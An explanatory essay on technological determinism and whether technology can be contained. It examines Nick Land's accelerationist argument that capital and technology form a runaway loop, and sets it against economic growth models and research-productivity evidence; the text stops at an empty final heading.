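# Whether the spread of technology reinforces itself and resists deliberate containment

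## What does it mean to say that technology drives itself and cannot be contained?

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. A stronger version, common in talk about artificial intelligence, adds that nobody can change that course because each advance leads to the next, rivals have to keep up with one another, and anyone who tries to stop falls behind. Opponents reply that people invent, fund, buy, regulate and sometimes refuse technologies, and that some societies have held a technology back for a long time. The dispute is much older than the computer. It matters for AI policy because a government that believes technology cannot be slowed is unlikely to try hard to slow it.

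Containment means deliberately limiting who can develop, hold or use a technology. Restraint is an actor's own decision not to develop or deploy a technology it could pursue.

### From invention to use

A technology passes through several stages before it changes how people live. First, someone invents it by working out that it can be done and how. Someone then develops it into a product that works reliably at an affordable cost. Next, it spreads among people, firms and countries, which is called diffusion. Finally, people use it, often for purposes the inventor never had in mind.

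Control can fail at one of these stages and hold at another. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so without Bell the world would probably still have had a telephone at about the same time. Yet Bell's company used its patents to decide who could make and operate telephones in the United States until the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Independent telephone companies multiplied only after that. Use can also be controlled separately. In many countries, for example, the police need a court's permission to tap a line.

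An invention can go unused even when nobody tries to block it. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx noted that some machines invented in England were used only in North America, and that some machines Germans invented in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were used only in Holland. He attributed this to wages. An employer gains from a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, so the machine goes unused where labour is cheap enough. The English did not use the Americans' stone-breaking machine, for example, because they paid the labourers who broke stones so little that the machine would have raised costs.

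### Positive and negative feedback

The claim that a process drives itself is a claim about feedback. In negative feedback, a departure from a set point triggers a response that brings the system back towards it. For example, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the furnace on when the room cools to 18 °C and off when the room returns to 20 °C.

Positive feedback is a process whose output raises its own rate, whether the effect is good or bad. If 100 dollars is deposited at 5% annual interest and the interest stays in the account, the account earns 5 dollars in the first year, 5.25 in the second, and nearly 10 in the fifteenth, because the interest also earns interest. After *t* years the balance is 100 × 1.05^*t*, which doubles about every fourteen years.

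The account's yearly additions grow even though the interest rate stays at 5 percent. So "speeding up" can mean larger steps at a constant growth rate, or it can mean that the growth rate itself is rising, which is a much stronger claim. The account also shows that a positive feedback can be real and still depend on a human decision in every cycle. The balance grows only as long as the owner leaves the interest in the account, and an owner who withdraws it every year will have 100 dollars forever.

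In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes the economic historian David Landes on the industrial revolution. Textile machinery created a demand for energy, and so for coal and steam engines. The engines and machines required iron, and making iron required more coal. The need to transport all these goods made railways and steamships worth building, which used still more iron and coal and opened wider markets for textiles, where the cycle had begun. But at each step, somebody had to judge that a mine or a railway would be profitable.

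### Five claims that usually travel together

The popular view that technology is unstoppable contains at least five separate claims:

1. Technological progress speeds itself up, because each advance makes later ones quicker or cheaper to reach.
2. The same inventions arrive whatever people choose. Take away any one inventor, firm or government and someone else gets there at roughly the same time.
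3. Competition forces adoption. Once one state or firm gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must take it up or lose ground.
4. Bans only delay.
5. One should therefore go along with the process, or hasten it.

Writers tend not to separate the claim that technology drives itself from the claim that it cannot be contained. Winner collects several examples, among them the philosopher Martin Heidegger's statement that technological advance "will move faster and faster and can never be stopped". The second claim does not follow from the first. An epidemic grows by positive feedback, since each case causes further cases, yet health authorities have stopped many epidemics. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, whom Winner also quotes, described a different mechanism, in which nations strong in science and engineering became so dominant that others had to take up these fields even against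 their own traditions. Heisenberg concluded that the process had gone "far beyond any control through human forces". But the pressure that nations put on one another is a human force, and they can sometimes agree to ease it, as they attempt to do through arms control treaties.

There are other ways for one of these claims to be true without the others. The same inventions might arrive slowly, whatever anyone chooses. Competition might force every army to adopt the rifle without forcing any city to build motorways. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made the competitive argument when the careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed him as Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. He said that technology merely opens the door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". This would explain why technologies are adopted, but not who invents what, or how fast.

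Unlike the other claims, the advice to go along with a technology or hasten it concerns what people ought to do, so economic history cannot justify it without some view of what is good. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the idea that choice makes no difference. Anyone who urges others to hasten a technology assumes that effort can make it arrive sooner, and it would take a further argument to show that no effort could delay it.

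### Preventing, delaying and steering

People who say that bans fail usually judge them by whether they prevent a technology from ever coming into use. Nearly every attempt at control has failed or will eventually fail by that test. Attempts at control can also have the lesser aim of delay, or the different aim of steering, which means changing the order, form or use of technologies without stopping development as a whole.

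"Only delay" can refer to delays of very different lengths. Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. He says the retreat from firearms lasted roughly 200 years, until American steamships under Commodore Perry arrived in 1853 and made it untenable, though historians dispute how complete the retreat was. Earlier in the same conversation, the host, Rob Wiblin, gave an example of a much shorter delay, suggesting that with early investment and better foresight people might have had practical electric cars five or ten years sooner.

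A ten-year delay and a two-hundred-year delay both count as "only delay", but they are very different results. A ten-year delay ends within the careers of the people who secure it, and its value depends almost entirely on what they do in the meantime, such as writing safety rules or training inspectors. The Tokugawa policy lasted two hundred years, or about eight generations, so for nearly everyone who lived under it, the delay was as good as prevention. But it also left the Japanese of 1853 facing warships they could not counter, a harm that a short delay would hardly have caused.

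Dafoe uses the seat belt as an example of steering technology. Seat belts do not depend on the combustion engine, so in principle inventors could have had them ready before cars spread, instead of decades later. Researchers can likewise prepare a vaccine before an expected disease arrives. Advancing technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that raise it is called differential technology development. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts that it can work often. Someone has to identify two workable technical paths, which is hard enough that businesses would pay well for the knowledge, and then predict where each will lead.

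### Where the idea comes from

Marx claimed that mechanising one trade forces related trades to mechanise. Machine spinning made machine weaving necessary, and the two together forced changes in bleaching, printing and dyeing. Railways and ocean steamers required masses of iron too large for hand methods, so industry had to "construct machines by machines". But Marx thought capitalists drove mechanisation, not the machinery itself. In his account, they introduced machines to cheapen goods and get more unpaid labour out of the working day, and did not use them where they failed to serve that end.

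The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954) went much further in *The Technological Society*. His subject was "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field of activity, that people arrive at rationally and that are the most efficient for their time. Economic plans and propaganda are technique as much as lathes are. Ellul claimed that technique "has become autonomous" and now obeys its own laws, leaving people no real independence from it. The breadth of his definition is a strength but also a weakness, because if every efficient method counts as technique, it is hard to say what historical evidence could count against him.

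Lewis Mumford, the American critic and historian, only partly earned his reputation as a determinist. Dafoe groups him with Ellul as someone who saw "the Machine" driving society with humans as its cogs. Yet in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), Mumford uses "the machine" as shorthand for the whole technological complex, including skills and knowledge. In a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Choice and the Machine* (2014), he writes that it "makes no demands and holds out no promises", since those come from people. He later grew gloomier, and in *Myth of the Machine* (1967) he described a "megamachine", a fusion of science, economy, technics and political power that he thought began in the age of the pyramids. Even then, he closed the second volume of that work, *Pentagon Of Power*, by promising that the gates of the "technocratic prison" would open as soon as people chose to walk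 out. He therefore held that people serve a system of power that they built and could leave.

Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for other people's belief that technology has escaped human control, though readers often take his title as an endorsement of it. He calls the belief "patently bizarre" on its surface but finds a fair amount of truth in it. One part is the "technological imperative", which means that whoever chooses a means must also supply everything it requires. A society that takes up the car, for example, must also find fuel, roads and repair shops. Another part is "drift", the piling up of consequences that nobody intended and few people tried to foresee.

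His best illustration is the snowmobile, which reached the Skolt Sámi reindeer herders of northern Finland in the 1960s. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied its use there. A schoolteacher brought in the first one for fishing trips. Herders adopted it because it made the annual roundup much faster, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept animals and people close together. The reindeer became wild. Herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families, under financial pressure from the price of the machines and their upkeep, sold their animals and left herding. An egalitarian community soon had clear winners and losers. Nobody had chosen these effects when the herders adopted the snowmobile.

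Winner concludes that runaway technology combines an actual process in the world with people's readiness to let it continue with little intervention. He calls this pattern a "voluntary determinism". His is the most useful of the older accounts for the question of containment, because people could change that readiness even if the process itself is hard to redirect.

### The camps today

Accelerationists hold that the joint growth of capitalism and technology is or should be intensified rather than restrained. The philosopher Nick Land describes the two as a single runaway feedback loop. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates a "techno-capital machine" as a source of abundance and treats regulation as an obstacle to it.

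*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 study of narratives about AI risk by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares Andreessen's text with two others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI systems more capable than humans could wipe out humanity, and wants governments to jointly halt or strictly limit their development. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on harms to marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three narratives present the path of AI as predetermined. That seems too strong, since by their own account one institute calls for a halt and the other describes AI as something people can reshape or reject.

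Many others who want AI governed accept that competition is fierce but still think laws, agreements or control over key inputs can slow, limit or redirect what happens.

The main scholarly opponents of technological determinism are the social constructivists, who hold that the choices of social groups decide which technologies get built and in what form. They have had little influence on public debate. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary observes that American public figures, including Senator Bernie Sanders, still describe AI as an outside force that people can only adapt to or put guardrails on. Dafoe attributes part of the scholarly disagreement to method. Researchers who study particular decisions closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries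 of growth tend to find patterns that no one chose. He thinks both groups may be right about what they study.

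## How does Nick Land argue that capital and technology form a runaway loop?

The British philosopher Nick Land holds that capitalism and technology are a single process whose results drive it further, and that humans serve this process without controlling it. He taught at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998, and worked there with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that combined philosophy and science fiction with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Much of his early writing is part fiction. *Fanged Noumena* (2011) collects his essays from 1987 to 2007, including *Circuitries* (1992), *Machinic Desire* (1993) and *Meltdown* (1994), which mix claims about markets with scenes from cyberpunk novels. Easier to follow are two later pieces, *Teleoplexy*, published in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), and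 *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017).

Land later turned to authoritarian far-right politics. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Tuomas, 2022), a Lithuanian study of Land's idea of capital, finds no fundamental break in his thought, because capital stays at its centre from 1988 to 2018. But no step in his argument about the loop depends on those politics, so readers can judge the argument separately.

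### The argument step by step

Land never sets the argument out in order. Pieced together from these texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. In a positive feedback circuit, speeding up is normal behaviour, and nothing outside has to push.
2. Commerce and industry form a circuit of this self-driving kind. Merchants who want more to sell pay for better machines, and better machines turn out more goods and more profit to invest. Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, writes that the two "mutually excite each other in a runaway process".
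3. Investment makes technology and economics nearly inseparable. Here Land borrows from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who held that production often becomes more effective by becoming more roundabout. A fisher who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week and far more afterwards. The net is both a technology and a piece of capital.
4. As the circuit closes, it relies less on anything outside itself. Profits pay for the next machines, machines help to make machines, and automation takes over work that people used to do.
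5. Means turn into ends. People first build machines to get things they want, but markets then select machines and firms for their productivity and asset value, and expanding production becomes the point of producing. "It grows in order to grow," Land writes.
6. Humanity is therefore the "temporary host, not its master". People carry the process from one invention to the next until machines can do so without them.
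7. Governments try to steady the process, but they have less time to act with every round.

The fifth step matters most because it answers the objection that somebody has to decide to reinvest. Land argues in *Meltdown* that investors profit from the market only by conforming to its rule of maximising profit. A mill owner who spends every year's earnings on paintings will soon face rivals with newer looms. Each owner is free to stop reinvesting, but will then lose business to those who continue.

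In *Machinic Desire*, Land adds that the process shapes what people want. He treats a rich investor trying to double 10 billion dollars as an impersonal mechanism, and he thinks "Do we want capitalism?" is a naive question because it assumes that people's desires are independent of capitalism and can be used to judge it. The argument from competition is sound wherever competition is fierce, though a monopoly or a state-owned company can ignore the rule for years. The argument from desire is weaker. Advertising and habit shape what people want, but this does not show that people cannot want anything else.

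Ireland (2017), a sympathetic interpreter of Land, explains the image of the host through Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, in which an anonymous writer warns that machines serve people in order to rule them, and reward whoever hastens their development. On Ireland's reading, people act as capital's external reproductive system, much as bees do for flowers. Land's argument therefore requires only that people keep copying and improving profitable machines, and the machines need no intentions, just as a flower needs none to be pollinated.

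### What he takes from Deleuze, Guattari and Marx

Land says that accelerationism has only ever talked about "deterritorialization", a term from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. It means loosening people, things or habits from the place, custom or authority that held them. Suppose village families farm strips of land by customary right, until a landowner encloses the fields to raise sheep for the wool trade and the families leave to look for wages in a town. Both the land and the families' labour are now for sale to anyone. The opposite is reterritorialization, as when a government ties the same people to a parish or a nation. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism did both at once.

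Land matches the first movement to positive feedback and the second to negative feedback, a pairing that is largely his own. Deleuze and Guattari wrote in *Anti-Oedipus* that the rules by which capitalism runs were not merely a cybernetic machine, a remark Land dismisses in *Circuitries* as "preposterous humanism".

In the passage that accelerationists quote most often, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. They consider the economist Samir Amin's advice that Third World countries withdraw from the world market, then wonder whether the answer might be to go further with the market and "accelerate the process", words they credit to Nietzsche. They pose this as a question, hedged with a "perhaps", but Land turns it into a doctrine: "The only way forward is through". As Tuomas points out, Land also dismisses Deleuze and Guattari's warnings about deterritorialization in their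 later book, *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). They hoped that groups of people would free themselves from capital, whereas Land describes capital freeing itself from people.

Land treats Marx in a similar way. In a speech of 1848, Marx said that protective tariffs were conservative, while free trade broke up old nationalities and drove the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. He supported free trade only because it hastened the social revolution. Land keeps the idea of speeding up capitalism, but not as a route to revolution. He argues that capitalism is always destroying its own earlier forms, so destroying it is the same as intensifying it. He has some reason to drop the revolution, since Britain repealed its tariffs on grain in 1846 and traded fairly freely for most of the next eighty years without a workers' revolution. But capitalism's survival under free trade does not show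 that it has escaped human control.

The French Marxist Jacques Camatte came close to Land's diagnosis in the 1970s. According to Mackay and Avanessian, Camatte concluded that capital had become independent of human will and had absorbed the workers who were supposed to overthrow it. He advised refusing the whole system and leaving it. Land, by contrast, wrote that revolution is "not a duty but a surrender". Both writers thought capital was out of control but gave opposite advice, so we can't tell from the diagnosis alone which of them was right.

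### Why he equates capitalism with artificial intelligence

In *Machinic Desire*, Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In a 2017 interview that Tuomas cites, he said more simply that capitalism and AI are the same process.

Land infers that a market is already a kind of thinking machine from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices coordinate knowledge no single planner could gather. For example, when frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises, drinkers cut back and growers elsewhere plant more, though few of them have heard about the frost.

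Land also argues that investment drives the loop. Employers gain by replacing paid workers with machines, in mental work as much as in weaving. In *Meltdown*, Land wrote that "markets learn to manufacture intelligence". In *Teleoplexy*, he expects prices to direct more and more capital into machines that copy and improve themselves. The result would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing pace. He calls this endpoint "Techonomic Singularity".

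Land's talk of an invasion from the future is harder to make sense of. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, takes Land to believe in "retro-causality", meaning that later events cause earlier ones. *Teleoplexy* can also be read without retro-causality. The price of a share depends on the profits that buyers expect, so expectations about products that do not yet exist already affect where workers and steel go. Investors who expect AI to be profitable pay for data centres, which make AI more likely. This requires only that people have beliefs about the future now, and those beliefs can be wrong. During the British railway mania of the 1840s, investors backed thousands of miles of track, but companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament authorised.

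Land is right that markets process information and that profit draws investment towards automation. In the first half of the 1990s he also expected AI to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, a prediction that no longer looks eccentric, as it did then. But this does not show that capitalism *is* an artificial intelligence. *Teleoplexy* puts intelligence on a single scale with complexity, connectivity and efficiency, and by that standard an electricity grid is intelligent too. Intelligence in this loose sense gives no reason to think that a market can plan, or notice and evade an attempt to regulate it. Firms and traders can do these things, but they are people or groups of people. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (2026), objects that Land turns a historical tendency into an agent in its own right.

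### Why the time to decide shrinks

In his 2017 introduction, Land says that the time available for making a decision is shrinking, so public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". Most people, he says, assume that if there was ever time to think, there always will be.

Suppose a legislature needs four years to study a technology, draft a law and pass it. If the technology's capability doubles every four years, the law will apply to something twice as capable as what the legislators studied, or sixteen times as capable if it doubles every year.

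This is the most useful part of Land's argument, and it requires no unusual beliefs about time or capital's purposes. It does require the growth rate itself to rise. If the doubling time stays at four years, the legislature is always one doubling behind. It falls further behind only if the doubling time shortens.

Slow institutions can also make decisions in advance. American stock exchanges have a rule that halts trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. The rule took effect on four days in March 2020, and nobody had to deliberate then because regulators and exchanges had done so years before. This works for events that people can foresee in outline, but Land's worry still applies to the rest.

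### Whether the claim can be false

In *Meltdown*, Land comes close to making a dated prediction. He lists the years at which modern culture passes through successive "compression thresholds": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before it, down to a single year. If the halving continued, infinitely many more thresholds would fall within the following year, converging on 2012.

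If some quantity doubled at each threshold, it would grow in proportion to 1/(2012 − *t*), where *t* is the year. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on a particular date, unlike money at compound interest, which is finite on every date. After the list of dates Land writes, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The year 2012 passed without any such event. A defender can reply that the essay is partly fiction, including the dates, but then the dates cannot count as evidence of acceleration either.

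His later definition of capital makes the problem worse. In the 2017 introduction he writes that anything able to feed social acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". The Soviet Union industrialised very quickly in the 1930s under state plans, with almost no private ownership of industry. By Land's definition, whatever drove that growth was capital for as long as the growth lasted. When growth slows, he can attribute it to "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions", which he treats as separate from capital. The claim that capital accelerates is then true by definition, and no record of fast or slow growth could count against it.

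Land is more careful in *Teleoplexy*, where he says that accelerationism has a real object only if a self-intensifying process of this kind exists. He says research should track that process "whether to confirm or disconfirm" the expected singularity. He adds that a negative result would still provide a good ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the proposed name for the period in which humans have transformed the Earth.

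The test would be hard to carry out. Land wants to use prices, but he gives three reasons why this is difficult. Prices only compare goods with one another. They include guesses about a future that may never come. And the people and programs that study prices also trade on what they find, which changes the prices. He also doubts that official statistics can register the capital that households build up in devices such as computers and 3D printers. By the end of the essay he concludes that only the finished process could understand itself, which means that the claim might be false but nobody would be able to find out.

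One can repair this by defining capital without mentioning acceleration, for instance as privately owned wealth that its owners invest for profit, and then choosing measures in advance. Economic historians could check whether growth in output per person has sped up over centuries. Other researchers could measure what share of investment goes ahead without a person's approval, or how long legislatures take to respond to a new product. Any of these measures could provide evidence against Land, and their results could differ.

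### Whether a runaway loop has to keep running

Even if the loop exists, it may slow down as it nears a limit. The standard model of this is logistic growth, which biologists use for populations with a limited food supply:

*dx/dt* = *rx*(1 − *x/K*)

Here *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its growth rate when it is small, and *K* is the largest size its surroundings can support. If *r* is 5 per cent a year, a population at half of *K* grows at 2.5 per cent, and one at nine tenths of *K* grows at 0.5 per cent. Yeast in sugar water behaves roughly like this. The positive feedback continues, since more cells still produce more cells, but the shortage of sugar increasingly cancels it. Land says that his thresholds in *Meltdown* follow a "logistic curve", which is an odd choice for a runaway process because a logistic curve levels off.

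People can also damp a loop on purpose. On early steam engines, rising speed made a pair of spinning balls swing outwards, which closed the valve and cut the steam. A central bank does something similar when it raises interest rates in a boom.

In *Circuitries*, Land addresses the objection that positive feedback destroys its own system if nothing checks it, quoting the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who held this view. Land answers that Sayre and others confuse two kinds of runaway. A short-range runaway, such as a speculative bubble, produces more of the same until it collapses. A long-range runaway keeps redesigning itself, so a limit on its old form does not apply to the new one. English ironmaking is a fair illustration of the second kind. Ironmasters who depended on charcoal would eventually have run short of wood, but in the eighteenth century they learned to smelt with coke made from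 coal, which raised *K* in the equation. Ireland makes the general point that feedback which lasts long enough changes a system in kind, not only in degree.

This is a good reply, and industrial economies have escaped many limits by finding substitutes. But feedback doesn't guarantee that they will find the next one in time. That depends on physics, geology, how hard the remaining problems are, and what people do. For this reason, Tuomas contrasts the singularity Land expects with the climate crisis, describing the crisis as a danger that capitalism's growth creates for itself.

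Land claims less than his reputation suggests. In *Teleoplexy*, he admits that explosions last "only in the most radically anomalous cases". He predicts that the typical practical concern of modern civilisation will be the controlled explosion, which he says people usually call governance or regulation. He thinks the path to a singularity will probably run through large bodies such as companies, states and intelligence agencies. Some of them, he thinks, might abort it in the name of "friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe for humans, or of a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. He also suggests that left-wing accelerationists could use the state to abort it.

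non.copyriot's *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* reads the same essay as saying that the process must prevail, because capitalism's only alternative is its own demise. Land's actual words support the weaker reading. In *CyberGothic*, another essay from the 1990s, he also concedes that even very complex technical systems cannot yet reproduce on their own, and so live in "parasitic dependence upon human social processes". A parasite in that position has to fear what its host might do. Land's texts give reasons to think the loop is dangerous and hard to control. They do not show that nobody can stop it.

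### Technology without capitalism

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's 2013 *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* separates technology from capital, which Land joins together. They argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back, and that the left should take over capitalism's machinery and planning tools and use them for other ends. They were impatient with a left devoted to localism and direct action, and wanted one "at ease with a modernity of abstraction, complexity, globality, and technology" (quoted by Mackay and Avanessian). Their position became known as left accelerationism.

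Land calls the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial". He relies on a definition that counts anything that accelerates as capital, so his claim is only as strong as that definition. Historical evidence is a better test, but it is mixed. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite without private investors, though rivalry with the United States drove them. In Chile, Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn, a telex network linking state-run factories. Officials used it in October 1972 to keep supplies moving during a strike by lorry owners. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project too early for it to show whether technology can advance quickly for long without capitalism.

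Patricia Reed, an artist and writer who sympathised with the manifesto, raised a different problem in the same anthology. She thought "reorientate" was a more honest name than "accelerate", noting that riders on a spinning fairground machine go very fast but stay pinned to the same spot. She also doubted that more turbulence would break capitalism, which had come out of the financial crisis of 2008 stronger. Her main question was who or what does the accelerating, and she found that the manifesto had little place for the people who would have to want the change. Her proposal amounts to steering technology without specifying how fast it should go.

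By 2017 Land thought that left accelerationism had become ordinary socialist politics again. He praised a younger group of online writers who called themselves unconditional accelerationists and sided with neither the left nor the right. Their position avoids the inconsistency of urging people to hasten something that nobody controls, but it has no programme and so gives a government or a voter nothing to do.

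### Labour, property and the state

Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, named accelerationism in order to attack it. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), he describes the view that the only way out of capitalism is to push it further, and immediately disagrees with it. Advice to embrace speed looks cynical to him because it asks people to come to terms with capitalism by becoming "hyper-capitalist subjects". Tyler credits him with warning that theorists of acceleration risk being thrilled by the destruction they describe. This criticism is about Land's attitude, and the loop could exist even if Land is wrong to enjoy it.

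Marxist critics dispute the mechanism. non.copyriot argues that computerised finance is speeding up while profit rates fall and states, households and companies sink into debt. If so, fast trading can coexist with a sluggish economy, so it is poor evidence that the whole system is accelerating.

Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, complains that Land makes capital the only agent and never pursues the question of who owns the machines and who enforces that ownership. Land partly answers this in *Teleoplexy*, where he says that legal ideas of ownership increasingly misdescribe capital that runs itself. Yet even if a trading program buys and sells all day without anyone approving the orders, somebody collects its gains and can switch it off, and that person's claim to the gains rests on courts and police.

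Land had himself made a similar point in a 1988 essay. He argued that capitalism needs poor workers close enough to employ but far enough away to exclude from political power, and he took South African apartheid as the model for the modern nation-state. On that account, borders and police help capitalism function. Within five years, however, he was describing states and nations mainly as things that slow it down.

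The earlier Land seems closer to the truth. In the early 1960s, for example, American military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that the country's firms made. Those orders helped manufacturers bring down the price until ordinary businesses could afford the chips. A government whose purchases sustain part of the loop can also stop buying. Land could reply that governments can't choose to stop, because a state that does so falls behind its enemies. But then rivalry between states is driving the loop, where he says capital does. In *Meltdown* he describes the reverse, with emerging world commerce wrecking one empire after another through a series of global wars.

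Recent scholarship gives further reasons not to treat the process as impersonal. Tyler argues that Land's vocabulary of machines obscures labour, colonial violence, law and class conflict, though he grants that Land captures a real feeling that change arrives before anyone can make sense of it. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, find that accelerationism strongly influences the outlook of Silicon Valley's leaders. They regard this outlook as the industry's shared ideology and link it to reckless AI development and a loss of faith in democracy. If they are right, the speed of the loop depends partly on the beliefs of its leading investors, which can change.

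A writer in Spike Art Magazine thinks that "techno-capital" already rules in some sense, though in a duller form than Land imagined, and cites the lack of labour protection as one sign. But labour protection is set by law, and Parliament limited the hours that children could work in British mills in the 1830s even though factory owners were competing fiercely and buying faster machines.

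## Does technological progress speed itself up?

Land never settled on a quantity that should be speeding up. Economists have written the loop as an equation, which data can contradict:

*dA/dt* = *c* × *A*^φ × *R*

*A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. *dA/dt* is the amount technology gains each year. *R* is research effort, such as the number of people doing research, and *c* is a constant that converts effort into gains. The exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) describes how existing technology affects the next discovery. As technology advances, each researcher achieves more if φ is above zero, because better instruments and earlier results help, and less if φ is below zero, because others have already made the easier discoveries.

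Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(φ − 1) × *R*. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as technology advances, even when old technology helps with new discoveries.

The feedback loop is complete when technology supplies its own research effort, so that *R* doubles whenever *A* doubles. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^φ. If φ is 0.2, each doubling of technology multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 8.7 and the one after that 7.6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 77 years, which is hyperbolic growth again. If φ is −0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71, so successive doublings take 10, 14, 20 and 28 years. Technology still contributes to research and grows without limit, but its growth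 rate keeps falling. If φ is exactly zero, the growth rate is constant, as with money at compound interest.

### When more people meant more inventors

For most of history, better technology produced more potential inventors because it fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, that everyone can use an invention once it exists, and that population rises to the number that current technology can feed. Under these assumptions, a larger population should grow at a faster rate.

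Kremer compared this with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Around AD 1, the population was about 170 million and growing by roughly 0.06 per cent a year. In the 1960s, it was more than 3 billion and growing by about 2 per cent a year. In between, the growth rate rose roughly in step with the population.

He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people means more inventions, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. In 1500, Eurasia and Africa supported nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

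The ranking fits, but with so few regions, other explanations fit too. For example, Eurasia also had more domesticable plants and animals. The oldest population figures are little better than guesses, but the growth rate rose so much over ten thousand years that errors in those figures are unlikely to explain the rise.

The loop then broke without anyone having to ban anything. From the 1960s on, people in one country after another chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced a proportionate number of new people to improve it further. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a hyperbola to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and their number was growing by less than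 1 per cent a year.

### Why more researchers did not bring faster growth

Modern economies can also raise research effort by moving people into laboratories. In an influential 1990 model, the economist Paul Romer set φ at 1, which makes the growth rate *c* × *R*. A country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, yet productivity growth had not risen. He concluded that φ must be below 1. In his version of the model, steady growth requires ever more researchers. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at *n*/(1 − φ), so progress slows when the number of researchers grows more slowly.

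Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the problem in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by calculating growth per researcher. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then divided the growth rate by that number. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen 41-fold.

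Whether technology can accelerate itself depends on how fast research gets harder relative to how fast technology improves. These results therefore do not prove that it cannot, although people often cite them as proof. Growth per chip researcher fell by about 7 per cent a year while chip density rose by about 35 per cent a year, so after each 1 per cent of progress, the next 1 per cent took only about 0.2 per cent more research effort. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. For the whole economy, growth per researcher fell by about 5 per cent a year while technology improved by less than 2 per cent a year, which puts φ near −2.

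Chip density rose more than a millionfold in the period, but the number of chip researchers rose only 18-fold, because someone had to raise, educate and pay each of them. If the number of researchers had grown in step with improvements in chips, chip research would have accelerated explosively. An AI system that could do research would remove this limit on the number of researchers, since a company could run more copies of it whenever it got more chips or found a cheaper way to run the model.

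*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) works through an example for the whole economy, using an equation that also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. It starts from an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, which it rounds to 4. It then supposes that AI research effort matches the human total and that the combined effort grows fivefold every year from then on. After a decade, technology would be about 50 times its starting level, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the normal pace, even with ideas getting harder to find at the steep rate Bloom and colleagues measured. The result depends almost entirely on two assumptions: that research effort keeps growing at a rate no economy has come close to sustaining, and that AI researchers can replace people at every step.

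### The circuit of money and computing power

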